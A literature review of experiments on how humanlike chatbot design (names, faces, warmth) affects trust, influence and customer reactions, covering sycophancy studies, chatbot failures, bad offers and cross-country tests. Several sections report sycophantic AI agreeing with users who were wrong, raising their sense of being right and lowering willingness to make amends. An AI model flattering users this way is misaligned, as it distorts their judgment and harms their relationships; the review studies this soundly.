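The most important difference between the two studies is probably what they compared agreement with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with criticism and found that agreement raised trust in the neutral AI. Sun and Wang compared it with balanced responses and found no average effect on authenticity. Both results would be expected if trust rises and then falls as a system becomes more approving.

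*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares critical, neutral, affirming, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic" AI replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell for the two most flattering levels. Perceived warmth was also lowest for critical replies, and in most conditions it fell again at the flattering end of the scale.

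A curve like this could produce both interactions even if users don't react specially to the *combination* of warmth and agreement. Suppose users respond only to how much the system seems to be trying to please them, and both warmth and agreement add to that impression. Adding warmth to a critical reply then moves the impression toward the peak of the curve, and trust rises. Adding the same warmth to a reply that already agrees may move it past the peak, and trust falls. As with the uncanny valley, a single curved relationship looks like moderation in a 2 × 2 table. An experiment would need several levels of both factors to distinguish this explanation from one in which only the combination makes users suspicious.

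Other evidence suggests that a single quantity is too simple. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. Uncritical agreement had almost no association with trust, while obsequiousness had a negative one (−0.26 and −0.34 in two sets of figures) and excitement a positive one (0.24 and 0.25). A warm manner can contain both fawning and excitement. Sun and Wang's compliments may have contained more fawning, and the friendly tone in study 2a more excitement. That could explain why warmth seemed to lower the agreeing agent's authenticity by 0.54 points but moral trust in it by only 0.22, although the errors are so large that chance explains the difference just as well.

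Study 2a by Cheng and colleagues had no middle condition, so it can't separate the effect of approval from that of criticism. They left that condition out after finding that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes one, comparing an agreeing AI with an impartial one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user. All of the AIs get the same instructions on tone. Adding a second tone to that design would make a much cleaner test of whether warmth moderates the effect of agreement.

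However, people do not necessarily favor the middle option. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed opinions with an AI in one of several personas. Trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the baseline, which was fairly sycophantic. The researchers did not vary humanlike style, so they could not test whether it changes this effect. Still, people can trust an AI with the ordinary level of flattery more than an objective one, which makes Sun and Wang's null average effect harder to generalize.

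### Trusting an adviser and being influenced by one

An adviser can influence someone's opinion about a matter without being trusted. Suppose a passenger asks Emma whether he was right to shout at a conductor, and Emma takes his side. He may suspect that Emma would side with anyone and still be persuaded not to apologize.

The two experiments suggest that warmth changes how people judge an agreeable system but not how much the system influences their own judgment. The claim about influence rests almost entirely on study 2a, where the evidence is fairly good. Agreement raised people's sense of being right by 2.07 points in the neutral style, and the interval for the interaction makes it unlikely that warmth removed more than 0.51 of those points, about a quarter. Warmth could also have removed nothing or added a little. These data don't suggest that a colder tone would protect users.

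The contrast between trust and influence is less secure. Proportionally, agreement's effect on moral trust vanished while its effect on people's sense of being right hardly changed. But in scale points, the interactions were −0.63 and −0.07, with overlapping intervals. Warmth might have reduced both effects by half a point, which would be enough to eliminate a small effect on trust but would barely change a large one on judgment. The researchers would have to test the difference between the two interactions directly to show that warmth affects trust and not judgment.

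The task may also have limited the effect of style. Participants read someone else's story, were told explicitly whether its narrator was in the wrong, and then rated how wrong the narrator was. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800 people who discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat. Agreement still raised their sense of being right, by 1.03 points, and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict, by 0.49. Its influence is therefore not limited to judgments of written stories. But this study did not vary the style, so it is unknown whether warmth matters more when users have a relationship at stake and eight turns to grow to like the adviser.

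Sun and Wang's experiment can't fill the gap, because its strongest result is about authenticity and its figures on entrenched opinions are too imprecise to show whether the agents' manner changed their influence.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, with one of three banners or no banner. A banner with only the words "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. Neither that warning nor a stronger one significantly changed people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends.

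The warnings had small effects on everything, though the pattern looks like the same split between trust and influence. The simpler warning lowered participants' sense of being right by 0.08 standard deviations (interval −0.19 to +0.03), so the true effect could be as large as the drop in moral trust. The researchers had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15, and neither warning meets that standard for the sense of being right. Every participant got the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't test whether a warning changes the effect of sycophancy. The experiment also isn't independent of the earlier work, since Cheng is a joint first author and the chatbot ran on the same instructions.

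Ibrahim and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the split. Agreement may influence people by making them feel understood, validated and cared for, rather than through their considered opinion of the source, and the warnings did not change those feelings. The researchers cite a marketing study in which flattery still influenced people who recognized it as insincere. If agreement works this way, making users more suspicious will not protect them much. However, a warm tone might be expected to strengthen those feelings, and in study 2a it did not noticeably strengthen the influence of agreement.

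The clearest evidence that warmth can change a system's influence comes from an experiment that didn't involve agreement. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued that they had exaggerated those risks. The assistant was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, emojis and praise for the user's questions. Independently, the assistant either did or didn't explain its points using the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The underlying arguments were the same for everyone.

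The researchers measured influence as the drop in people's confidence in the experts on a 100-point scale. Warmth reduced the assistant's influence by 7.2 points without the personal references but increased it by about 4 points with them (an interaction of +11.3 points). Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references fit a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one. Neither warmth nor the references detectably changed trust.

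This is the reverse of study 2a, where warmth changed an evaluation of the AI but not people's judgment. Warmth can therefore affect more than what people think of the adviser. The effect was limited to confidence, though. When participants decided again whether to approve the budget, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved it rejected it, regardless of the assistant's manner.

The results may differ because the warmth accompanied different content. Yazan and colleagues' assistant argued about a public budget and never took the user's side, and praise and emojis may have made it seem less competent on a technical question. In study 2a, the AI judged participants' own behavior, and people who have just been told they did nothing wrong have less reason to care whether the AI sounded professional.

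## Errors, failures and unwelcome outcomes

Researchers disagree about whether humanlikeness improves or worsens customers' responses when a chatbot fails. In one set of experiments, angry customers thought worse of a company if its chatbot had a name and a face. In another, customers were more inclined to avoid a company if its failing chatbot had neither.

### Angry customers of a phone company

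*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 461,689 chats between a mobile phone company's customers and its chatbot in one European country, from September 2016 to August 2017. The chatbot appeared as a cartoon of a young woman, with a name and a profile page that listed her likes and dislikes. Customers rated 34,639 of the chats (about 7.5%) on a scale of one to five stars, and the average rating was 2.16.

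Every customer saw the same chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare designs. Instead, they counted how often each customer typed the chatbot's name and took this as a sign that the customer saw it as humanlike. They used software to measure anger as the share of angry words. In chats without anger, using the name had no clear link with satisfaction, but the link became more negative as anger rose. The interaction was −0.167 per point of anger, on the model's satisfaction scale (not stars), and only just reached significance (p = 0.05). The model adjusted for how well the chatbot had understood the customer and for how few customers leave ratings.

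This is thin evidence for such a large set of records. Customers used the name about 0.03 times per chat, so if the rated chats were typical, at most about 1,100 of them contained it. The interaction depends on the even smaller number that also contained angry words. One published figure also doesn't match the model's coefficients. At one standard deviation above average anger, the coefficients imply that using the name lowers satisfaction by 0.35, as the paper reports. At one standard deviation below, they imply a gain of about 0.22, but the paper reports a loss of 0.329. No chat could be at that lower point, because its share of angry words would have to be negative. A cruder analysis that only divided customers into angry and not angry did give the expected pattern, with a loss of 0.573 among the angry customers and no significant effect among the rest.

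I is also unclear what the name means in an angry message.

Typing the AI's name could show that the customer sees it as a person, or it could just add emphasis, as in "Emma, you are useless." When customers used positive language, typing the name was associated with higher satisfaction (interaction 0.051, p = 0.001). That would make sense if the name just emphasizes whatever mood the message expresses. Customers who used the name were also more likely to be angry, so name use and anger may not be separate influences.

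### Four experiments with Jamie

Crolic and colleagues then varied the chatbot's design in four experiments. Online participants imagined needing a camera for a trip and having trouble with the order, then went through a simulated chat that consisted largely of drop-down menus. The plain chatbot was called "the Automated Customer Service Center", while the humanlike one was called "Jamie", had a face and referred to itself as "I". To make some participants angry, the researchers added delays, time on hold and transfers between representatives to the story.

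| Experiment and situation | Outcome | Plain | Jamie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, calm customers | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.44 | +0.28 |
| First, angry customers | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.09 | −0.49 |
| Second, angry, problem unresolved | Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 | −0.78 |
| Third, angry customers | Intention to buy (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 | −0.84 |
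| Fourth, angry, no warning | Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 3.90 | −0.73 |
| Fourth, angry, warned | Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.32 | +0.07 |

In the first experiment (197 people analyzed), the effect of humanlike design on satisfaction was 0.77 stars lower among angry customers than among calm ones (p = 0.02 for the interaction). The gain among calm customers was not significant. In a parallel experiment with sadness instead of anger, sad customers were more satisfied with Jamie, the humanlike chatbot (2.53 stars), than with the plain one (1.90). A bad mood alone therefore doesn't make humanlike design harmful.

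Customer anger is separate from the chatbot's performance, however, and only the second experiment varied both performance and humanlikeness. Its analysis included 365 people, all of them angry. The chatbot either answered both of the customer's questions or gave vague product information and promised that a representative would follow up. After the vague answer, opinion of the company was 5.06 with the plain chatbot, 4.69 with a faceless Jamie and 4.28 with the full version. When the chatbot solved the problem, opinion did not differ significantly between the designs. This is what one would expect if failure lowers opinion of the company more when the chatbot is humanlike, but the interaction between humanlikeness and performance fell short of significance (p = 0.07).

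The researchers attribute the harm to expectancy violation. In the third experiment, with 171 people, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale) but rated their performance about the same (3.88 against 4.09). However, the humanlike design raised expectations among calm customers as well as angry ones, and the effect of expectations on purchase intentions did not differ significantly between the two groups. Even among angry customers, the estimated effect through expectations was only 0.07 points, compared with a 0.84-point difference in purchase intentions.

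The fourth experiment provides better evidence because the researchers changed the expectations themselves. All 302 participants were angry, and half of them read a warning that the chatbot might not cope with complex situations and that they should not get their hopes too high. The warning removed Jamie's disadvantage (interaction p = 0.04), but only partly by raising opinion of the company when the chatbot was Jamie, which rose by 0.42 points. It also lowered opinion of the company by 0.38 points when the chatbot was plain. The warning included the words "I'm just a bot", so it may have made Jamie seem less human as well as less capable.

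The company's records have an advantage over the experiments because the customers had real problems with their own phones and bills. Some of their anger also arose during the chat, whereas the experiments set it in advance with a story. But only the experiments compared a humanlike chatbot with a plain one. In the records, the customers who treated the chatbot as a person may also have differed from the others in some other way, which only random assignment can rule out. A company could combine these strengths by randomly assigning its customers to one design or the other.

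### Failed bookings

In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues found the opposite preference. In three experiments, participants looked at screenshots of a chat in which an agent failed to make a booking, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they would avoid the brand. The humanlike chatbots had names and pictures.

In the first experiment, 286 business students imagined trying to reserve a restaurant table. Avoidance averaged 5.31 after a failure by a human agent, 5.62 after one by a humanlike chatbot and 5.95 after one by a plain chatbot. In the second, with 169 people in Britain, avoidance was again lower for the humanlike chatbot than for the plain one (5.12 against 5.46). In the third, 176 patients at a large hospital in South Asia imagined failing to get a doctor's appointment, and the gap was much wider (3.46 against 4.66).

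The hospital experiment also varied why patients imagined needing a follow-up, which was either a critical condition after heart bypass surgery or minor tooth pain. The chatbot's style was either social, with friendly phrases, or focused on the task.

| Brand avoidance (1 to 7) | Humanlike | Plain | Advantage of humanlike design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, social style | 2.88 | 5.88 | 3.00 |
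| Heart surgery, task style | 3.54 | 3.87 | 0.33 |
| Tooth pain, social style | 3.78 | 4.06 | 0.28 |
| Tooth pain, task style | 3.58 | 3.88 | 0.30 |

Nearly all of the benefit is in the first row, and most of that comes from how badly the plain chatbot did. After heart surgery, the social style lowered avoidance by 0.66 points for the humanlike chatbot but raised it by 2.01 for the plain one. The social script in the restaurant experiment included "Yes, Dear. Happy to help." Similar phrases could easily sound like mockery from a nameless program that has just failed to find a heart patient a doctor. The result may reflect misplaced friendliness more than the benefits of a name and a face. With only about 22 patients per group, the three-point gap is probably also an overestimate.

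The restaurant experiments give mixed support to this picture. Among the British participants, humanlike design reduced avoidance by 0.74 points with the social style and by only 0.09 with the task style, a significant interaction. Among the students, it reduced avoidance by 0.41 when the table was for a wedding anniversary and by 0.23 when it was for an ordinary dinner. The difference of 0.18 has a margin of error of roughly 0.4, so it is weak evidence that the stakes change the effect of humanlike design. Kuanr and colleagues found a significant interaction between stakes and type of agent, but this is due in large part to the human agent. Its failure led to less avoidance when the dinner was important.

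Every agent in these experiments failed. Customers might have preferred the humanlike chatbot by the same margin after a successful booking. If so, humanlikeness would make customers like a chatbot more whether or not it failed, and would not soften the effect of failure.

### Looking for the cause of the clash

Anger is the most obvious explanation for the two teams' different results. Kuanr and colleagues did not make people angry before the chat, so their participants resemble the calm customers in Crolic's first experiment, who if anything preferred the humanlike chatbot, Jamie. If anger is the explanation, the two teams' findings are consistent, and humanlike design helps a failing chatbot unless the customer is already angry.

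The hospital experiment does not contradict this, because it did not test whether people who arrive angry respond differently to the two designs. That would be a test of moderation. Kuanr and colleagues measured anger but ruled it out only as a mediator. The plain chatbot's failure did not make patients angrier than the humanlike one's, so anger can't explain why they avoided the plain chatbot's brand more.

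Crolic's pretests raise a more serious problem. Separate groups rated how angry each story would make them on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, the "calm" story scored 5.46 and the angry one 6.06. In the third, the calm version scored 3.63 and the angry one 5.46. Calm customers in the first experiment were thus about as angry as angry customers in the third, yet Jamie did harm only among the latter. The pretest groups were small, at about 25 people per story, but the scores are hard to reconcile with a fixed level of anger above which humanlike design backfires.

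In both angry stories, the company's representatives had also already kept the customer waiting and passed her around. A chatbot that presents itself as "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant" may have seemed like another of those representatives. If so, the harm came from earlier bad service by people, and a customer angry about something else might not mind Jamie.

The stakes do not explain why these findings conflict. Kuanr and colleagues found that humanlike design helped most when the booking mattered most, but the customers in Crolic's study needed their camera in time for a trip and still responded worse to Jamie, the humanlike chatbot.

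The choice of outcome seems unlikely to explain the difference in results. Kuanr and colleagues suggest that customers blame a human agent for a failure and spare the brand. If a humanlike chatbot shielded the company in the same way, satisfaction with the chatbot would fall while opinion of the company held up. But Jamie also lowered angry customers' opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it, and not wanting to buy from a company is very close to avoiding its brand.

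The format could also matter. Crolic's participants met Jamie first and then worked through the chat, which gave them time to form expectations, whereas Kuanr's participants spent a minute looking at a conversation that had already failed. If inflated expectations cause the harm, the harm should be weaker when people have little chance to form them. An experiment could test this by showing half of the participants a screenshot and letting the other half chat.

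### Advisers that become unreliable

In *Almost human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments on how trust changes as an adviser's mistakes accumulate. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers was more resistant to breakdown, which the researchers call trust resilience. Greater uncertainty magnified this difference, but it largely disappeared when the advisers made humanlike efforts to repair trust.

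A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), did not support this. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They first guessed alone, then saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and made a final choice. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently for the four agents, but the researchers found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each participant saw recommendations from all four agents, which may have encouraged direct comparisons.

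The term "resilience" makes continued trust in an adviser sound desirable, even when the adviser has become useless. The interesting question is whether humanlike design makes people less sensitive to the quality of advice.

*Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025) independently varied whether an AI teammate was reliable or unreliable and whether it was humanlike or plain, in an experiment with about 44 people. Participants had 90 seconds to work out where each of 30 Google Earth images came from, with suggestions from a human teammate and the AI teammate, who usually disagreed with each other. The AI's answers were scripted. After each image, participants marked which teammate had influenced them more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

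| Influence of the AI (0 to 100) | Unreliable AI | Reliable AI | Effect of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.5 | 76.8 | +15.3 |
| Humanlike | 65.2 | 68.8 | +3.6 |

The effect of reliability on the AI's influence was 11.7 points smaller when the AI was humanlike (p = 0.042). Reliability also raised the share of correct answers less with the humanlike AI, from 54% to 69%, than with the plain AI, from 46% to 73% (interaction p = 0.025).

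Bailey's averages don't really support the paper's conclusion that humanlike cues create a risk of overtrust when the AI is unreliable. The unreliable AI had only 3.7 points more influence when it was humanlike, which is not a significant difference, and people who worked with the humanlike version got more answers right than those who worked with the plain one. The difference was larger for the reliable AI, which had 8 points less influence when it was humanlike. With about 11 people in each group, the interaction between humanlikeness and reliability may not be real. If it is, it may mostly mean that people gave a humanlike AI less credit for being right.

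*Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on experiments with videos, reports that users may base their trust more on how well an agent performs than on its humanlike looks or behavior.

All of this assumes that people notice the errors, since humanlikeness can hardly change how they punish an error they have not recognized. The phone company's chatbot often failed visibly, by misunderstanding the question. A language model is more likely to understand the question and give a fluent but false answer, and the user may find out much later or never. Two experiments on eyewitness memory in *Do not fear your robot overlords* come closer to that situation. People watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with false details, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement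 misled them in either experiment, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted the source.

Language models may also have changed the expectations on which Crolic's explanation depends. Crolic and colleagues predicted that angry and calm customers would react more alike once chatbots performed as well as their humanlike design suggested, but they did not expect this to happen soon. Even chatbots with no name or face now converse fluently, so users may expect nearly as much of the plain version as of the humanlike Jamie, and be nearly as disappointed when it fails.

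### Good and bad offers

A chatbot can also disappoint people by correctly telling them something they don't want to hear. A passenger who asks for a refund and is offered much less than he expected may wonder whether the railway is trying to cheat him. He would hardly suspect this if the chatbot misread a timetable.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News?*, compared customers' responses to the same kinds of offers from AI agents and from people. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When it was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human. The researchers attribute both results to perceived intentions. On their account, customers react less strongly to an AI because they don't suspect it of selfishness when the offer favors the company or credit it with kindness when the offer favors them.

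Customers saw stronger intentions in the AI when it was made more humanlike. A generous refund from Emma should therefore earn the railway more gratitude than the same refund from the plain chatbot, and a stingy refund should earn it more resentment. Garvey and colleagues present humanlike design as a way for companies to get credit for better offers and limit blame for worse ones, though by their reasoning companies would limit blame by leaving the humanlike features out. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* likewise recommends humanlike AI for unexpectedly good news and warns that it can arouse suspicion when the news is bad. Crolic and colleagues cite a related finding that giving a brand human qualities made price increases seem more unfair to some customers.

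A newer experiment fits the idea that people take bad treatment from a machine less personally. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers out of anger, although any offer above zero would leave them better off. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports that participants made more economically rational choices when they believed their opponent was an AI. But the experiment compared an AI opponent with a human one, and the same difference may not appear between a plain AI and a humanlike one.

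Intentions may also explain why human agents did best in Kuanr's experiment and worst with Garvey's unfavorable offers. A clerk who can't find a table has probably tried, while a clerk who makes a poor offer may be looking after the company. If people react to a humanlike chatbot partly as they would to a human in both situations, the railway would do better to have Emma apologize for a failed booking and the plain chatbot announce a meager refund. Customers might be better off with the reverse, since they resist a poor offer less when it comes from a machine. Garvey and colleagues flag using AI to deliver such offers as an ethical concern.

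## Experiments on topic, framing and country

Emma's warmth might please a tourist who is planning a weekend away but annoy a commuter who only wants a platform number. The experiments on agreement and errors mostly treated humanlike design as a possible moderator of the effects of what the chatbot did. But the effect of humanlike design may also depend on the user's country, the topic of the chat or what the user believed beforehand. Either variable in an interaction can be called the moderator, as with the invented trust scores. The distinction still matters in practice, because a railway can choose its chatbot's name and tone but not its passengers' nationality or expectations.

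### One chatbot in six countries

In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in countries such as Indonesia and Mexico found the same chatbot much more humanlike than people in countries such as Germany and Japan did. The correlation between these ratings and a country's cultural distance from the United States was 0.52, but with only ten countries the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.16 and 0.87. Some of the differences between countries may also arise because people use rating scales differently or because the model, GPT-4o, writes more naturally in some languages than in others. Ratings rose with age until people's late forties and then fell. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did light and heavy users of AI.

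The team's second experiment avoids most of these problems because it compared versions of the chatbot within each country. The researchers varied two factors independently to make four versions, which they tested with 2,400 people. The first factor, which they call design characteristics, covered appearance and delivery, such as the chatbot's name, its slang and the varying speed of its replies. The machinelike design had a robot emoji and answered quickly and evenly. The second factor was conversational sociability. A sociable chatbot was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while an unsociable one stuck to the facts and the task. The most humanlike version combined the humanlike design with sociable conversation.

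Humanlike design characteristics alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.204 points on a five-point scale, sociability alone raised them by 0.181, and both together raised them by 0.386. The separate effects add up to 0.385, so there is no sign that either factor strengthens the other. But the margin of error is about 0.19, so a modest interaction is still possible.

To measure trust through behavior, the researchers had participants play a game for a cash bonus. Each player got 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return, so players who trusted it to share would send more. Players sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002, a difference in standard deviations). An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a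 chosen size, ruled out differences of 0.2 standard deviations or more. This is much better evidence of little or no effect than an ordinary non-significant result.

Humanlike design increased engagement, with people sending more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). Conversational momentum may explain part of this difference. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, and the researchers had instructed it to ask follow-up questions, which people may answer even if they aren't enjoying the chat.

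An average effect of zero on trust could hide gains in some countries and losses in others. In exploratory analyses, humanlike design made Brazilians more inclined to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend. They also wrote more and reported more trust in it, but did not show more trust in the money game. Japanese participants, by contrast, were less inclined to use the chatbot again, saw it less as a friend and reported less trust when it combined humanlike design characteristics with low sociability.

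These country results are only suggestive. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects in this field are smaller. Comparing three versions with the plainest chatbot on six outcomes in six countries takes 108 tests, and about five would reach significance by chance even if design made no difference. The researchers did not report a test of whether the effects differed between countries. A comparison of the effects in Brazil and Japan, for example, would have a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations.

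If the Japanese result is real, humanlikeness may not be the cause, since even the most humanlike version did not significantly raise perceived humanlikeness in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines has made Japanese users expect more of them and notice more easily when they seem inauthentic. A more mundane possibility is that users found slang and emojis from a stranger rude without any accompanying warmth.

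Users' responses may also depend on psychological traits that nationality doesn't capture. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues had 100 people write to two versions of a language model, only one of which used anxious language. People with anxiety felt a stronger connection to the anxious version. A chatbot's personality may therefore matter as much as how humanlike it is overall.

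### Does humanlikeness need competence?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue from the flat trust scores that humanlikeness increases trust only when users also see the system as competent and as sharing their goals. In their experiment, the humanlike versions seemed no more competent or intelligent than the plainest one.

The experiment couldn't test this claim, which is about an interaction between competence and humanlikeness. A test would need a competent chatbot and an incompetent one, each in a humanlike and a plain version. The researchers measured perceived competence but did not vary competence, and all four of their chatbot versions ran on the same model. Their data are compatible with the catalyst theory, but also with the simpler idea that people trust systems that seem competent and that humanlikeness adds nothing at any level of competence.

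The data pose a problem for the theory that humanlikeness builds trust in a system that already seems capable. In the ten-country study, 90% of participants rated the same model as at least somewhat intelligent, so under this theory the humanlike versions should have gained some trust. Perhaps participants felt no shared purpose with the AI. The researchers told them that it aimed to maximize its own points in the money game, which made it risky to send points however friendly the chatbot had been. But participants' ratings of trust, which had no money depending on them, did not rise significantly either.

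Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, came closer to the necessary test. They instructed a Gemini chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, varied independently. Each of 58 participants had two exchanges with the chatbot for each of the nine combinations and rated it after every pair. Another 57 people did the same with affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding what the user thinks and feels).

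The table gives the change in average ratings, on seven-point scales, when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

| Trait of the chatbot | Humanlikeness | Trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 | +0.41 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant | +0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.24 |

The chatbot's warmth had the largest effect on how humanlike it seemed, while its competence had the largest effect on trust. This helps explain how a design change can raise perceived humanlikeness without changing trust, as in the six-country experiment. If the two ratings mostly depend on different things, no catalyst is needed to explain that result.

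If the catalyst theory is right, warmth should increase trust more when the chatbot is competent. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and competence on trust (p = 0.900). But judging by the published standard errors, the difference in warmth's effect between minimal and maximal competence has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the average effect of warmth on trust. The experiment's design was suited to testing the theory, but the estimate is too imprecise to reject it, and warmth is only one part of humanlikeness.

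In Kadambi and colleagues' study, warmth reduced frustration on average, by 0.74 points from minimal to maximal warmth, and the interaction between warmth and competence was not significant for humanlikeness (p = 0.154). These results don't support the claim in their discussion that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less humanlike and more frustrating.

Most of the effect of warmth came from the increase from minimal to medium, which raised humanlikeness by 1.02 points. Going from medium to maximal added about 0.29, which was not significant. This fits a threshold for social responses, which could also explain some of the weak effects in the six-country experiment. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even their plainest version may have been past the point where extra warmth makes much difference.

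### Personal and factual topics

Users may have little reason to care whether a chatbot is warm when they chat about food and other everyday subjects, as in the six-country experiment, but they might care more when they seek relationship advice. Kadambi and colleagues therefore assigned each participant either a factual topic (biology or nineteenth-century American history) or a personal one (relationships or a healthy lifestyle).

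Participants rated the chatbot as more humanlike on personal topics than on factual ones. In the group where its warmth and competence varied, the average ratings were 4.09 and 3.32. Closeness was also higher on personal topics in this group (2.51 against 1.68), but trust did not differ significantly. Humanlikeness ratings were similar in the group where empathy varied (3.92 and 3.24).

These figures show only a main effect of topic, although the paper's abstract says personal topics "amplified" the effects of warmth, competence and empathy. If personal topics did amplify the effect of warmth, going from a cold to a warm chatbot would have raised humanlikeness by more than 1.31 points on personal topics and by less on factual ones. Kadambi and colleagues report no specific comparison of this kind, and write that topic and its interactions explained little additional variation.

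The result is useful even as a main effect. A railway that measures how humanlike its chatbot seems may get different ratings from passengers asking about train times and passengers stranded overnight, even if the chatbot's design stays the same. But the topic may have changed the chatbot's replies as well as users' perceptions, since advice about a breakup contains more talk of feelings than an explanation of photosynthesis. Each person also discussed only one topic, so the comparison in each group is between two sets of about 29 people, even though the study included more than 2,000 exchanges.

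A German team varied how personal the conversation was and, in a separate comparison, whether people thought their partner was human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students take turns answering questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The questions either kept to small talk or invited people to reveal more about themselves. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by real students and others by a language model, PaLM 2, writing as fictional students.

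In the emotional conversations, the AI's answers created more closeness than the human ones did when participants thought that they were writing to a person. The researchers had expected real people to have their biggest advantage there. The AI's fictional students disclosed more about themselves, which seems to have made participants feel closer to them. When told that their partner was an AI, participants felt less close to it and wrote shorter answers, though they still felt some closeness.

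The label in this study changed how human the partner seemed, and this difference was much larger than that between a chatbot with a name and one without. The study also shows a limit on honest design, because the AI gained closeness by describing the lives of invented people, and an openly artificial chatbot like Emma can't truthfully talk about a childhood. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had told their chatbot not to claim human characteristics, which may be one reason its humanlike features had modest effects.

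### Good news and bad news about AI

A news story about medical breakthroughs from AI may leave readers open to a friendly machine, while one about errors and lost privacy may leave them wary of it. Researchers call this choice of emphasis framing. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026), Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger crossed framing with humanlike and machinelike cues in two experiments in Germany, one with an article and one with a live chatbot.

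In the reading experiment, 862 people read a news story about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The story emphasized either progress or risk. It described the chatbot in humanlike terms such as warmth and empathy, in machinelike terms such as precision and objectivity, or in neither way. The researchers predicted that both kinds of description would help most in the progress story.

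The opposite happened. The table shows trust in AI on a seven-point scale, relative to the group that read the risk story with neither description. The figures come from the researchers' model coefficients and apply to people with average scores for knowledge, use and opinion of AI.

| Trust relative to the risk story without a description | No description | Humanlike | Machinelike |
|---|---|---|---|
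| Risk story | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress story | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |
| Effect of progress framing | +0.43 | +0.03 | −0.05 |

The humanlike description raised trust by 0.28 points in the risk story but lowered it by 0.12 in the progress story, an interaction of −0.40. The interaction for the machinelike description was −0.48, and only this one remained significant after correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.04, versus 0.11 for the humanlike description).

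Both interactions depend heavily on one group, the people who read the risk story with no description of the chatbot. Their trust was low, while the other five groups were within 0.2 points of one another. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that any description may have reassured people who had just read about the dangers, and that readers of the progress story needed no reassurance. Another possibility is that this group of about 144 people happened to be unusually distrustful.

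The pattern depended on whether the story characterized the chatbot at all, and had little to do with whether the description was humanlike or machinelike. The humanlike description produced 0.20 points less trust than the machinelike one in the risk story and 0.12 points less in the progress story, so framing changed the difference by only 0.08 points.

In the chat experiment, 868 people read a story about AI and labor shortages that emphasized either progress or risk, then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and gave terse, factual answers. The story's framing did not significantly change the effect of the chatbot's design on any outcome. For trust, the interaction between framing and design was −0.04 points, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.26.

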